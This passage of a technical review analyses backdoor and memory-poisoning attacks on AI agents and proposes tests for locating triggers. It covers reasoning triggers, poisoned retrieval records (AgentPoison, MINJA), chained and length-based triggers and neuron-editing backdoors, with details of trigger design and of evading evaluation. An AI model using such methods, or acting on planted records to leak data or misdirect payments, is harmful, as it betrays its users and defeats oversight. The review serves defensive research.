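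Guo and colleagues also tested how activation varied by step in GPT-4o's solutions, with a trigger that added 1 to a number before an addition. When the trigger appeared in step 1 or 2, the backdoor activated about half the time. In step 3 it activated 94% of the time, and in the few solutions with six or seven steps it always activated in the last steps. They suggest this is because later steps combine earlier results. But most of the 125 problems needed only two or three steps, so the figures for later steps come from few cases.

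Their most practical example is a chatbot that writes code to generate verification codes. If words such as "bank" or "secure" appear in its reasoning, the chatbot replaces a secure random-number function with a predictable one. The trigger score was 98.0% and the code still worked, so a programmer who only ran it would see no problem. However, a user who wants a verification code for a bank will probably mention the bank, in which case the trigger could just as well be the word in the request.

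### Would a different thought change the result?

The same doubt applies to the arithmetic triggers, because the problem largely determines which operations its solution needs. Suppose that a request `q` always led to the same reasoning, `r(q)`. Any rule `T` about the reasoning could then be rewritten as a rule about the request:

`T'(q) = T(r(q))`

A model can write different reasoning for the same request, so a tester can check whether the request or the reasoning triggers a backdoor by holding the request fixed and changing the reasoning. Varying only the request cannot distinguish the two.

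Imagine a chatbot with a retrospective trigger that doubles the final result if a plus sign appears in the solution. The user asks how many pencils there are in three boxes of five. The tester stops the model before it reasons and inserts one of two thoughts:

- `3 × 5 = 15`
- `5 + 5 + 5 = 15`

Both thoughts are correct. If the chatbot answers 15 after the multiplication and 30 after the addition, the request can't be the cause of the difference, and the plus sign is a reasoning trigger. If it answers 30 both times, the trigger is probably in the request. The tester should repeat this with other problems and wordings, in case the model is reacting to some other difference between the two thoughts.

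As in the test for prompt injection, the tester needs an unaltered copy of the agent as a control. If the tester inserts "I will use the attacker's tool" into the translation agent's thoughts, the agent will probably call that tool, but a clean agent might too, since agents generally follow their plans. Such an edit shows that thoughts influence actions, but it is not evidence of a hidden rule. A reasoning trigger should be harmless to the clean copy, as the plus sign would be.

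To test whether a reasoning step is a carrier, the tester leaves the trigger in the request, deletes the planted step from the reasoning and lets the model continue. The step was carrying the payload if the payload disappears, but if it still appears, the model can get from trigger to payload without that step.

The main experiments in *DarkMind* did not edit the reasoning while holding the request fixed. Its direct comparisons with BadChain placed the trigger in the user's request, so they show how well DarkMind's hidden instructions work but not whether a pattern in the reasoning activates them. Activation varied by step, which suggests that the reasoning matters but could also reflect a mixture of causes. *BadChain* removed and shuffled reasoning steps in the examples the model read beforehand, not in the solution it was writing.

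*The Model Plants the Trigger*, which used the trigger word "dormant", comes closer. Gemma usually obeyed a harmful request if it had written the word in its earlier reply, but seldom if the attacker's question had failed to elicit it. However, the word appeared in a visible reply from an earlier turn, and the replies with and without it also differed in other words.

Testers can use the same natural variation in reasoning without inserting anything, by running one request many times and comparing the runs where the pattern appeared with those where it didn't. This is easier than editing, but it needs more runs if the model nearly always solves a problem the same way.

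### Hijacked reasoning and reasoning that users can't see

*Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that could keep people from catching a backdoor in an agent's reasoning before it does harm. The trigger is a fixed text in the request that changes both the model's visible reasoning and its answer. The attacker distributes the backdoor as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users attach to an open model. Chang and colleagues report that the method works on several open-weight models.

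The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to give a harmful answer after harmless reasoning, or even after reasoning that favours a refusal. In the second, it learns to write reasoning that fits the harmful answer. After the first stage, anyone who checks only the reasoning could miss the harmful answer.

This design also makes it unclear whether the final reasoning causes the harmful answer. The model learned to produce that answer from the trigger before it learned the matching reasoning, so the reasoning may only accompany the answer. Deleting the reasoning while keeping the trigger would help test this. If the model still gave the harmful answer, the reasoning would be a target of the attack but not a necessary carrier.

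Many services show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning makes little difference to an attack like Back-Reveal, because the user already sees a helpful answer and the evidence is in the tool calls. An operator who logs those calls can inspect them without seeing the agent's reasoning.

Whether users can see the reasoning matters more when the reasoning carries the payload. Guo and colleagues point out that BadChain's extra step often doesn't follow from the steps before it, so an attentive reader might notice it. Users who see only the final number lose that clue. But hidden reasoning also can't help the attacker by persuading users to trust a bad answer.

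Guo and colleagues tried to make the visible solution less suspicious to readers. They instructed the chatbot to work out a correct solution internally and then keep the altered one as similar to it as possible. For o1, the average similarity between the two was 99.6% under the best setting. Changing one number in a solution leaves it almost identical to the original, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The instructions also told the chatbot to calculate a statistical distance between the two texts, but it isn't clear whether the chatbot did so.

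Another experiment suggests that the attack can work even if the model doesn't write out its check for the trigger. When Guo and colleagues told GPT-4o not to print the checking steps, the trigger score on a set of commonsense questions fell only from 85.6% to 82.8%, and the success rate after activation from 67.2% to 64.5%. A search for written signs of the check would have missed most of these cases.

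When the trigger is in hidden reasoning, an outside tester can't see whether it appeared and can't replace one reasoning step with another. The tester can still try many requests, but this can't show whether the backdoor responds to a reasoning step or to a topic in the request. The provider, or anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware, can read the full text and replace steps in it to find out.

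A thought hidden from the user can still trigger a payload several steps later if the harness passes it back to the model. If the harness deletes old thoughts after each action, they can no longer act as triggers directly, but the agent may reread one that it has already written to a file or memory record.

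## Poisoned agent memory

An attacker can backdoor an agent without changing the model's weights by adding to its memory a record that takes effect only under a condition the attacker chose.

### How records get into memory and out again

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes an agent that works through a series of sessions, each with one task. The memory system saves material after each session and searches for relevant records before the next:

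`M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)`

`c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)`

`M_t` is the content of the memory after session `t`, starting from an empty `M_0`, and `τ_t` is the session's trajectory. `U` covers the steps the system takes when it saves, such as extracting facts or merging new records with old ones. In the second equation, `x_t` is the user's request, `ρ` is the retrieval method and `c_t` is the text that the harness adds to the model's context. The search in session `t` covers only `M_{t-1}`, so a record saved in session `t` can first affect session `t+1`.

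Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, describe a common way to index such records. Each record is a pair `(k, v)`, in which the key `k` is a past request and the value `v` is the agent's solution. An encoder, which is a separate model, turns the key into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. When a new request `q` arrives, the harness encodes it as well and compares the two embeddings:

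`sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (|E(q)| |E(k)|)`

Here `E` is the encoder. The result, called cosine similarity, reaches its maximum of 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction. The harness retrieves the `K` records with the highest similarity, and the model reads them as worked examples.

Suppose the shopping agent keeps records of past orders in this form. A user asks for black sneakers, and the harness retrieves the three most similar orders. If these include records planted by an attacker, in which the agent looked only at Adidas sneakers and the customer was satisfied, the model may well look only at Adidas sneakers too. The model is working as intended, since developers give agents such records so that they repeat what has worked.

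### Which component holds the rule

Memory attacks raise the question of whether the weights, the prompt or the memory holds the rule that links the trigger to the payload. This is separate from the question of where the trigger appears.

| Attack | Component that holds the rule | Where the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Adidas agent that reacts to "sneakers" | Weights | Request |
| Adidas agent that reacts to search results | Weights | Observation |
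| BadChain | Prompt | Request |
| DarkMind | Prompt | The model's own reasoning |
| AgentPoison | Memory | Request |

The rule can also be in the weights while the trigger is in memory. For example, a shopping agent with the Adidas backdoor in its weights might have a genuine record in memory of the user's last order, a pair of Adidas sneakers. When the harness retrieves that record, the brand name could trigger the backdoor, although nobody has tampered with the memory.

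A tester can tell these cases apart by swapping the model or the memory for a clean one. If a clean model produces the payload with the suspect memory, the memory holds the rule. If the suspect model produces it even with a clean memory, the rule is in the weights. If the payload needs both the suspect model and the suspect memory, the memory may supply only the trigger, as in the example of the genuine order. The repair depends on the result, because replacing the model would not remove a rule held in memory.

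### AgentPoison

In AgentPoison, the attacker can add a few records to the agent's memory, for example because an outside company hosts the memory. The key of each planted record is an ordinary request with a trigger phrase added, and the value contains a harmful action. When a later request includes the phrase, the harness retrieves the planted records and the model imitates them. A driving agent might then stop suddenly, or an agent that manages health records might delete a patient's data.

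A trigger phrase picked at random may not retrieve the attacker's handful of records from among thousands. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised the phrase so that requests containing it would have embeddings close to one another and far from those of ordinary requests. The nearest neighbours of a triggered request are then the attacker's records, which ordinary requests seldom retrieve. The procedure also favours phrases that read naturally and make the model more likely to copy the harmful action. It requires access to the encoder, but phrases optimised for one encoder often worked on others.

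In this backdoor, the encoder and the search determine whether the condition `T(q)` holds, and the model supplies the payload. In Yang and colleagues' shopping agents, the trained weights did both.

The researchers attacked a driving agent with 23,000 past experiences, a health-record agent called EHRAgent with 700, and a question-answering agent. The last of these searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages, a shared document collection rather than a record of its own experience. Each agent ran with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 3, and with two kinds of encoder. The table gives averages over these four versions:

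| Agent | Poisoned records | Retrieval success | Target action after retrieval | End-to-end success | Change in normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of 23,000 (0.09%) | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | −0.4 points |
| Question answering | 4 of 10,000 (0.04%) | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | −1.8 points |
| Health records | 2 of 700 (0.3%) | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | +2.0 points |

The attack succeeds at retrieval only if every retrieved record is poisoned. It succeeds end to end if it has its intended effect on the environment, such as a collision.

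The abstract of *AgentPoison* claims an average attack success rate above 80% with a poisoning rate below 0.1%. Across all versions, only the retrieval success rate exceeded 80%, averaging 81.2%, while end-to-end success averaged 62.6%. The health-record agent's poisoning rate was about three times the stated 0.1% limit.

Even the 62.6% is hard to interpret. In one version of the health-record agent with Llama 3, every retrieval returned only poisoned records and the agent performed the target action in 21.5% of cases, yet the end-to-end rate was 65.6%. At least two thirds of those successes must have happened without the target action. This agent was right only 37.7% of the time when nobody attacked it, so some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes. An end-to-end rate for unattacked agents would help show how many were, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

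Chen and colleagues found that the attack reduced accuracy on normal tasks by an average of 0.74%, with individual results ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3.3. With only one poisoned record in the database, retrieval still succeeded 62% of the time on average.

The trigger doesn't have to appear word for word. When GPT-3.5 rephrased it in requests to one version of the driving agent, the attack's end-to-end success rate fell only from 56.8% to 49.7%. The attack therefore depends partly on the phrase's meaning, and a user who happened to express the same idea might set it off by accident.

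### MINJA, an attack through ordinary questions

AgentPoison requires the attacker to write to the agent's memory, and the trigger phrase must appear in a user's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that attackers often have no access to the memory or to other users' requests. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker interacts with the agent only by sending it queries, as an ordinary user would. The main assumption is that all users share one memory.

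Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. They ask the agent ordinary questions about A, but add a claim that leads it to begin its reasoning with a false link between the two patients. The agent stores the question together with this reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the added claim each time until it is gone. The agent keeps producing the false link because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples. The memory then contains a normal question about A followed by reasoning about B.

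From then on, anyone who asks about patient A can set off the backdoor. Like "sneakers", the trigger is part of an ordinary request, in this case a number or name, rather than a secret phrase.

Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of patients, drugs, products or terms in each setting:

| Agent | Injection success | Attack success | Change on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, one patient swapped for another | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
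| Health records, one drug swapped for another | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 points |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 points |
| Question answering, GPT-4 and GPT-4o (same averages) | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 points |

On average, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack 76.8%. An injection counts as successful when the agent produces the false reasoning in answer to the attacker's own question. The attack success rate measures how often the agent produces the same reasoning in answer to somebody else's question, which is harder to achieve. The question-answering agent lost 10 points, probably because the harness retrieved too few ordinary examples.

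The shopping agent worked in WebShop, the simulated shop from the Adidas experiments. A customer who asked for one item got another that the attacker wanted to promote, and the attack almost never failed with GPT-4o. It did not require training a model or supplying poisoned traces.

MINJA needs a much higher poisoning rate than AgentPoison, though. In the tests on the shopping and health-record agents, the attacker contributed 15 questions alongside 50 ordinary ones, more than a fifth of the total. The share of poisoned records was probably higher still, because the attacker submitted each question several times, shortening the claim each time.

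### Whether genuine records protect the agent

Genuine records can displace an attacker's among the retrieved examples. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate of the attack that swaps patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Swapping drugs still worked 88.9% of the time, and swapping products 97.8%. They suggest that questions about patients are short and similar to one another, so the harness often retrieves a record about somebody else. Poisoned records can also displace one another. A second attacker's success rate at swapping patients fell from 50% to 30% when a first attacker had already planted records, in the one pair tested.

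In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper drop. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of which concerned the victim. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B.

The attack appears to have weakened for different reasons in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, injection success also fell, to 26.67%, because poisoned records reached the context less often. With Llama, injection still succeeded almost every time, but the model's answers followed the correct examples.

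Sunil and colleagues describe the original tests as idealised, with little initial memory. That is only partly fair, because Dong and colleagues also mixed in 50 ordinary questions. More importantly, those questions never mentioned the victim. A genuine record about the same patient will usually match a new question about that patient more closely than any of a hundred records about other people. If this is right, a long history in the agent's memory makes a patient fairly safe, and the attack mainly threatens new patients.

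The retest was also small, covering one pair of patients and two attack questions, compared with 15 in the original. It retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Doubling the attack questions to four made no significant difference. The results show that a few genuine records can defeat a weak attack, but a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

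*MemPoison* (2026) questions the assumption that memory systems save text verbatim. Many extract and rewrite information first, which can remove or change a trigger. Its attack disguises the trigger as a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) attributes the success of its attack, GhostWriter, to memory systems that lack security rules. Restricting what the agent may save and screening what it retrieves greatly reduced the attack's success while keeping the agent useful.

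*MemIncept*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that effective injections in earlier attacks often looked malicious, while inconspicuous ones often had little effect. MINJA's early questions, for example, look malicious because they openly contain the false claim.

### Records that outlast the session

MINJA requires repeated contact with the agent. The attack in *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) needs only one untrusted tool call, such as reading an email written by the attacker. The email plants a record in the agent's memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as finance, and the agent then leaks the user's data. This is a query trigger rather than an observation trigger, because the email only delivers the record and the user's request in a later session activates it.

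When users share an agent's memory, a record planted by one user can harm another. A Princeton University blog post describes an attack on Eliza, an agent that can send payments. A malicious user plants a fake system message in its memory. When a legitimate user later asks for a transfer, the agent sends the money to the attacker's wallet. The fake message persists across sessions and affects the agent on every platform where it uses the same memory, such as Discord and Twitter.

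Researchers have found similar weaknesses in commercial products. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. A single poisoned object could spread between sessions, users and subagents, which carry out parts of a task. Habler says the method no longer works. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), describes a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the test, indirect prompt injections altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries, which carried malicious instructions into later sessions.

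*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory, and nine structural weaknesses that make those channels exploitable. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites one attack that works entirely through web pages the agent reads, and another that disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tools the agent chooses. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges records of the agent's past reasoning. The model has no access to earlier sessions except through its records, so it can't check forged reasoning against what it actually wrote.

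*MemoryDojo* distinguishes two ways a poisoned record can persist. The original may stay in memory, or it may propagate into new records. Propagation follows from the two equations, because the retrieved text `c_t` influences the trajectory `τ_t`, which `U` then saves. For example, the shopping agent might imitate a planted Adidas order and store its own purchase as another success. Deleting the planted order would leave the second record in memory, and that record accurately describes a purchase the agent made.

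### What step-by-step evaluation missed

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied how memory attacks develop over time. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (September 2026) is a shortened version of the researchers' own account, which Stuff published in full. According to the Russian report, the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access.

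The researchers simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on language-model agents with memory. They studied four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. For each attack, they recorded the agent's behaviour through the whole sequence, not only whether the attack succeeded.

Evaluations that judged each step separately could miss backdoor triggering and slow drift until the effects appeared in later interactions. The researchers compare the memory to an employee's notebook where somebody has secretly written that a certain person's requests already have approval. The note has no immediate effect, and the employee may finish several unrelated tasks normally. It causes harm when that person makes a request and the employee checks the notebook.

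The first session's trajectory contains no harmful action, and the later request (`x_t` in *MemoryDojo*'s notation) contains nothing suspicious. Only the retrieved text (`c_t`) connects them. A tester who sees one prompt and one reply at a time cannot learn where that text came from. Gao and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *MemPoison*, found that checks on new records can also miss an attack, because a record can look harmless when the agent saves it and do harm only in combination with a trigger or other records.

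In some attacks, the agent's behaviour also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A tester who saw the warning signs fade might have stopped too early.

The researchers simulated the attacks, so the study doesn't estimate how common they are in practice. Their account also doesn't give the share of attacks that escaped step-by-step evaluation, so it shows that the gap exists but not how large it is.

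### Backdoor or misinformation?

A backdoor needs a trigger condition, but some poisoned records don't seem to have one. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant forged records of successful tasks in an agent's memory, and the agent then imitates them. They describe the result as behavioural drift without a trigger.

One could reply that every record in a searchable memory has a trigger, because the harness retrieves it only for certain requests:

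`T(q) = 1` if the record is among the `K` nearest to `q`

This is true, but the formula also fits ordinary mistakes. Suppose the shopping agent has wrongly recorded that a shop accepts returns for 10 days, when the real limit is 30. This error satisfies the formula because it affects only questions about returns.

If a competitor planted the note to drive customers away, the attack would be deliberate, hidden and conditional, but it would still seem different from AgentPoison. The agent would be reasoning correctly from a false claim, since anyone who believed the note would give customers the same wrong answer. In AgentPoison, no false belief about the road would make the trigger phrase a reason to brake. The phrase matters only because the planted examples pair it with stopping.

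A tester can find out whether a poisoned record works as misinformation or more like a rule by giving the agent the truth from a reliable source. If the agent reads the shop's real returns policy and corrects itself, the record was working as misinformation. If the payload persists, the record works more like a rule. Arora and Menon observed the first outcome in *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacker learned to plant false records that the agent retrieved, but the agent often still answered with the correct value from its tools. This was a student project at Stanford, so the evidence is limited.

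MINJA uses misinformation to create a backdoor, so it belongs in both categories. Its record contains a false claim about where a patient's data are, which checking the database might correct. But the attacker also chose which patient triggers the attack, and requests about other patients give normal results, which fits the definition of a backdoor.

Whether MemoryGraft creates a backdoor depends on how selective the retrieval is. If the attacker designed the forged records so that the harness retrieves them only for sneaker orders, they have a topic trigger like the one in the Adidas agent. If the harness retrieves them for nearly every task, or loads them at the start of each session, the attacker has given the agent a bad habit but not a backdoor.

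An agent's behaviour alone can't show that somebody planted a record in its memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tests agents that remember that their user is, for example, impatient or careful with money. In 105 scenarios with seven frontier models, such memories affected tool calls to which they weren't relevant. A user's real thriftiness could therefore lead an agent to choose a cheaper and worse tool for an unrelated job, much as a planted record might. The agent's owner can tell the two apart only if the memory system stored the source of the record.

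## Delayed, chained and cumulative activation

A forged memory record can delay a payload by whole sessions, but a backdoor can also stay inactive for many steps within a single task. The payload may wait for a suitable moment, require several triggers in sequence, or depend on something that builds up as the agent works.

| Kind of activation | When the payload begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the first step after the trigger arrives | A shopping agent searches for Adidas as soon as the user mentions sneakers |
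| Delayed | At a later step that suits the payload | An agent lists the files and changes directory, then deletes everything in it |
| Chained | As several triggers arrive in a fixed order | A shopping agent reacts to a secret word, then to certain pages of the shop |
| Cumulative | When some quantity passes a threshold | A chatbot leaks the conversation once it has grown long enough |

For the first two kinds, payload timing is a single number, `p − s`. It is 1 for the shopping agent and 3 for the file-deleting agent, whose trigger is in the request and whose payload begins at step 3. Describing a chain's timing requires an arrival step for each trigger. With cumulative activation, the arrival step is the step at which the quantity passes the threshold.

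The distinction between delayed and chained activation is not sharp. The file-deleting agent must reach a directory before it can empty it, so the observation confirming the change of directory acts a little like a second trigger. But the attacker didn't choose that observation as a secret condition, and any agent doing the same task would see it.

### Three triggers in a row

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, backdoored agents that shop in WebShop, the simulated shop from the Adidas experiments. The payload is to buy the most expensive item. The attacker first explores the shop to find a route to that item, then picks distinctive text from the pages along the route as triggers. An attack has three steps:

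1. The request contains the rare string "tq", and the agent takes the first harmful action.
2. That action brings up a page with the second trigger, and the agent takes the second harmful action.
3. The next page contains the third trigger, and the agent takes the third harmful action.

In slightly simplified notation, the condition for the harmful action number `k` is

`C_k = (tr_k ∈ o) ∧ (S = {tr_1, ..., tr_{k-1}})`

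Here `tr_k` is trigger number `k`, `o` is the newest text the agent has received (the request, in the first step), `S` is the set of triggers the agent has already seen and acted on, and `∧` means "and". A trigger enters `S` only if all the earlier ones are already there, so the triggers have to arrive in order.

If no trigger has appeared, the agent works normally. If a trigger has appeared but the next one is missing or out of order, the agent takes a rollback action, which stops the harmful sequence and restores normal behaviour.

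The training data include separate examples of each of these cases. Clean examples are the most common, followed by examples with the correct chain, then interrupted chains, then triggers in the wrong order. Qiu and colleagues trained the models with LoRA and tested them on 393 trajectories.

| Model | Success at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Average success | Average false trigger rate | Rollback when the chain breaks |
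|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The averages slightly overstate how often the whole attack works. On Qwen3-8B, the attack's success rate was higher at step 3 than at step 2, so the step 3 rate can't be the share of all attacks that completed the first three steps. If each rate counts only attacks that succeeded at the earlier steps, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the rates, which is 95% for Qwen3-8B and 92% for Llama.

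The false trigger rates are more informative than in many backdoor studies because the tests included every incomplete combination of triggers as well as ordinary requests. AgentLM-7B had the highest rate, taking the harmful action 4% of the time when it saw only the third trigger. Llama never took the harmful action on an incomplete chain, but when the second trigger was missing, it rolled back in only 57% of cases.

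Qiu and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images of the shop as input. Their summary table gives a success rate of 1.00 at the third step for this model, but the detailed results give 0.75. The lower figure is probably correct, because all eleven of the model's numbers in the summary are identical to those for AgentLM-7B, which suggests a copying error. The summary's rollback rate of 0.99 at the third step is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results, which include a rate of 0.26 for one of the four incomplete chains. With the detailed figures, the chance of completing the whole attack falls to about 74%.

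### Does the backdoor make an agent more robust?

Qiu and colleagues claim that their backdoor "paradoxically" improves an agent's robustness. They compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned only on clean examples, in the normal shop and in two faulty versions. In one faulty version, the first result the agent received was blank, and in the other, each result had a 30% chance of being replaced by an unrelated one. The table gives task success after clean fine-tuning, then with the backdoor.

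| Model | Normal shop | Blank first result | Random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.07 |

The claim holds for AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, which other researchers had already trained on WebShop. For the two general-purpose models, the backdoor lowered performance or left it unchanged in every test, and Qwen3-8B fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in the normal shop. Qiu and colleagues point out that these two models still mostly beat their untrained versions. But the untrained versions scored only 0.00 or 0.01, so any training on shopping tasks would probably have helped.

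Even the gain for AgentLM-7B looks more like general competence than robustness. The backdoored model was better at shopping, but with random results it kept 69% of its normal score (0.47 of 0.68), about the same as the clean model's 70% (0.39 of 0.56). The best evidence for robustness is AgentEvol-7B with a blank first result, where the backdoored model kept nearly all of its normal score and the clean model lost almost a third.

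The improvement may come from the many examples in the poisoned data where the agent recovers after something expected is missing, rather than from the backdoor itself. These examples are useful practice for a faulty shop, and Qiu and colleagues also credit the training data. Training a model on clean examples plus harmless examples of recovery would show whether the triggers and harmful actions add anything. If they don't, the improvement is hardly paradoxical, but it still matters to a buyer because an agent that handles errors unusually well can still contain a backdoor.

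### How rare is a chain of triggers?

A backdoor with three triggers may be much harder to find by testing than a backdoor with one, depending on how the triggers are related.

Suppose that a backdoor needs three unrelated cues, each present in 1% of tests. The chance that all three appear in the same test is

`0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001`

or one in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing the payload even once. If the cues must also arrive in one particular order, and all six orders are equally likely, the chance falls to one in six million.

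In a causal chain, the earlier harmful actions bring about the later cues. The general formula is

`P(c1) × P(c2 | c1) × P(c3 | c1, c2)`

where `c1`, `c2` and `c3` are the cues and the vertical bar again means "given". If the first cue always leads to the second, and the second to the third, the result is `0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01`. The same 10,000 tests would then set off the whole chain about 100 times. The first cue alone decides how rare activation is.

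The Chain-of-Trigger backdoor is of this causal kind. Ordinary tests would miss it because nobody types "tq", but they would also miss a single-trigger backdoor that used the same string. The agent also takes its first harmful action on "tq" alone, so a tester who happened to enter the string could notice odd behavior before the second trigger arrived.

The chain gives the attacker control over a longer task. The agent uses each trigger to confirm that it is still on the planned route, and the rollback lets it recover if it isn't. But the attack depends on the shop staying mostly unchanged. If the shop stopped selling the most expensive item or rewrote its page, a trigger could disappear.

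Requiring unrelated cues would hide a backdoor better, but it would also make the backdoor nearly useless to an attacker who relies on the cues appearing together by chance. In the formula `A = n × r × s`, unrelated cues reduce `r`, the share of tasks that set off the payload, for customers as much as for testers. They suit an attacker who can plant all the cues. Many plausible combinations fall between unrelated cues and cues that cause one another. For example, "server" and "database" tend to appear together, though neither causes the other.

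### Lazarus and the late trigger

An agent can also behave normally for several steps because its trigger hasn't appeared yet. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration of Lazarus, the Microsoft technique that rewrites a few of a model's neurons. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B and asked the agent to repair a server. The agent worked as expected for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script.

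The payload followed its trigger immediately, so those three quiet turns were not a delay between the two. If the error was the observation from the third turn, the trigger arrived at step 3 and the payload began at step 4, giving a payload timing of 1.

The technique works on the model's last feed-forward layer, one of the blocks that process the model's internal state at each token. Zeng and colleagues look for dormant neurons there, meaning neurons whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. The activation of neuron `n` is

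`a_n(h) = silu(g_n · h) × (u_n · h)`

where `h` is the internal state and `g_n` and `u_n` are two lists of weights. The function `silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))` is close to zero when `z` is strongly negative and close to `z` when `z` is large. The neuron then adds `a_n(h) × d_n` to the model's state, where `d_n` is a third list of weights that makes some output tokens more likely.

The attacker sets `g_n` and `u_n` so that the neuron stays almost inactive on ordinary text but responds strongly to the trigger, then points `d_n` towards one token of the payload. Each neuron supplies one token, so a seven-token payload needs about seven neurons. The payload tokens form a causal chain, since each one helps to activate the neuron for the next. The second neuron responds to the trigger together with the first payload token, the third to the trigger and the first two tokens, and so on.

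In the paper's main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a short message. Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer was enough to backdoor Nemotron-Terminal-8B. With 23 training samples, seven of them triggered, the model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases, whether the trigger was in the request or came later. It never did so without a trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. With an observation trigger, the attack's success rate was 51.0% with 23 samples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

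The edit had little visible effect on ordinary work. The clean Qwen model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions each solved 37. Each model attempted each task once, so the difference of four could be due to chance.

These success rates measure whether the model predicts the payload at the right point in a recorded task. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests with agents acting freely would help show whether the results extend to complete attacks. Most recordings were also short, with at most two model calls. In recordings of up to eight calls, the results for Qwen and Gemma left room for improvement, and the researchers suggest that improving them might take more training data or longer optimisation. A single edit was also unreliable across harnesses, producing a complete, correctly formatted action in 26% and 75% of cases for two agent formats used in training, and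 in 40% for a new one.

Zeng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal state whether a trigger was present. The classifiers did better with observation triggers than with request triggers, and they still beat chance when the researchers cut the text off just before the trigger. The surrounding task therefore helps predict the trigger, so a neuron fitted to such data might respond partly to the situation, such as a payment task, and not only to the exact string.

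If the trigger is a common error message such as "Connection refused", anyone who tests the agent on broken servers will probably set off the backdoor. A trigger date in 2027 would hardly ever appear in tests run in 2026, unless the tester changed the computer's clock.

### A conversation that grows too long

A cumulative trigger needs no particular message at all. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the model's input as the trigger. Language models need information about the position of each token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". An attacker who supplies training data can teach a model to use that information as a signal. For an input `x` with `L(x)` tokens, Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of condition:

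- **Threshold:** `L(x) ≥ τ`, so the backdoor is active for every input of at least `τ` tokens.
- **Band:** `τ_1 ≤ L(x) ≤ τ_2`, so it is active only within a range of lengths.
- **Exact:** `L(x) = τ`, so it is active at a single length.

In a news-classification task, all three kinds worked at least 96% of the time on the models tested. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. Unlike the text classifier that counts its trigger's occurrences, these models needed no added counter because they already track position.

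The experiment closest to an agent used a chatbot that could call tools. The payload was a call to an email tool with the conversation history in the message. A simulated user kept talking until the conversation was long enough to activate the backdoor, without typing a trigger phrase.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Made the malicious call | Included the real history |
|---|---|---|---|
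| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
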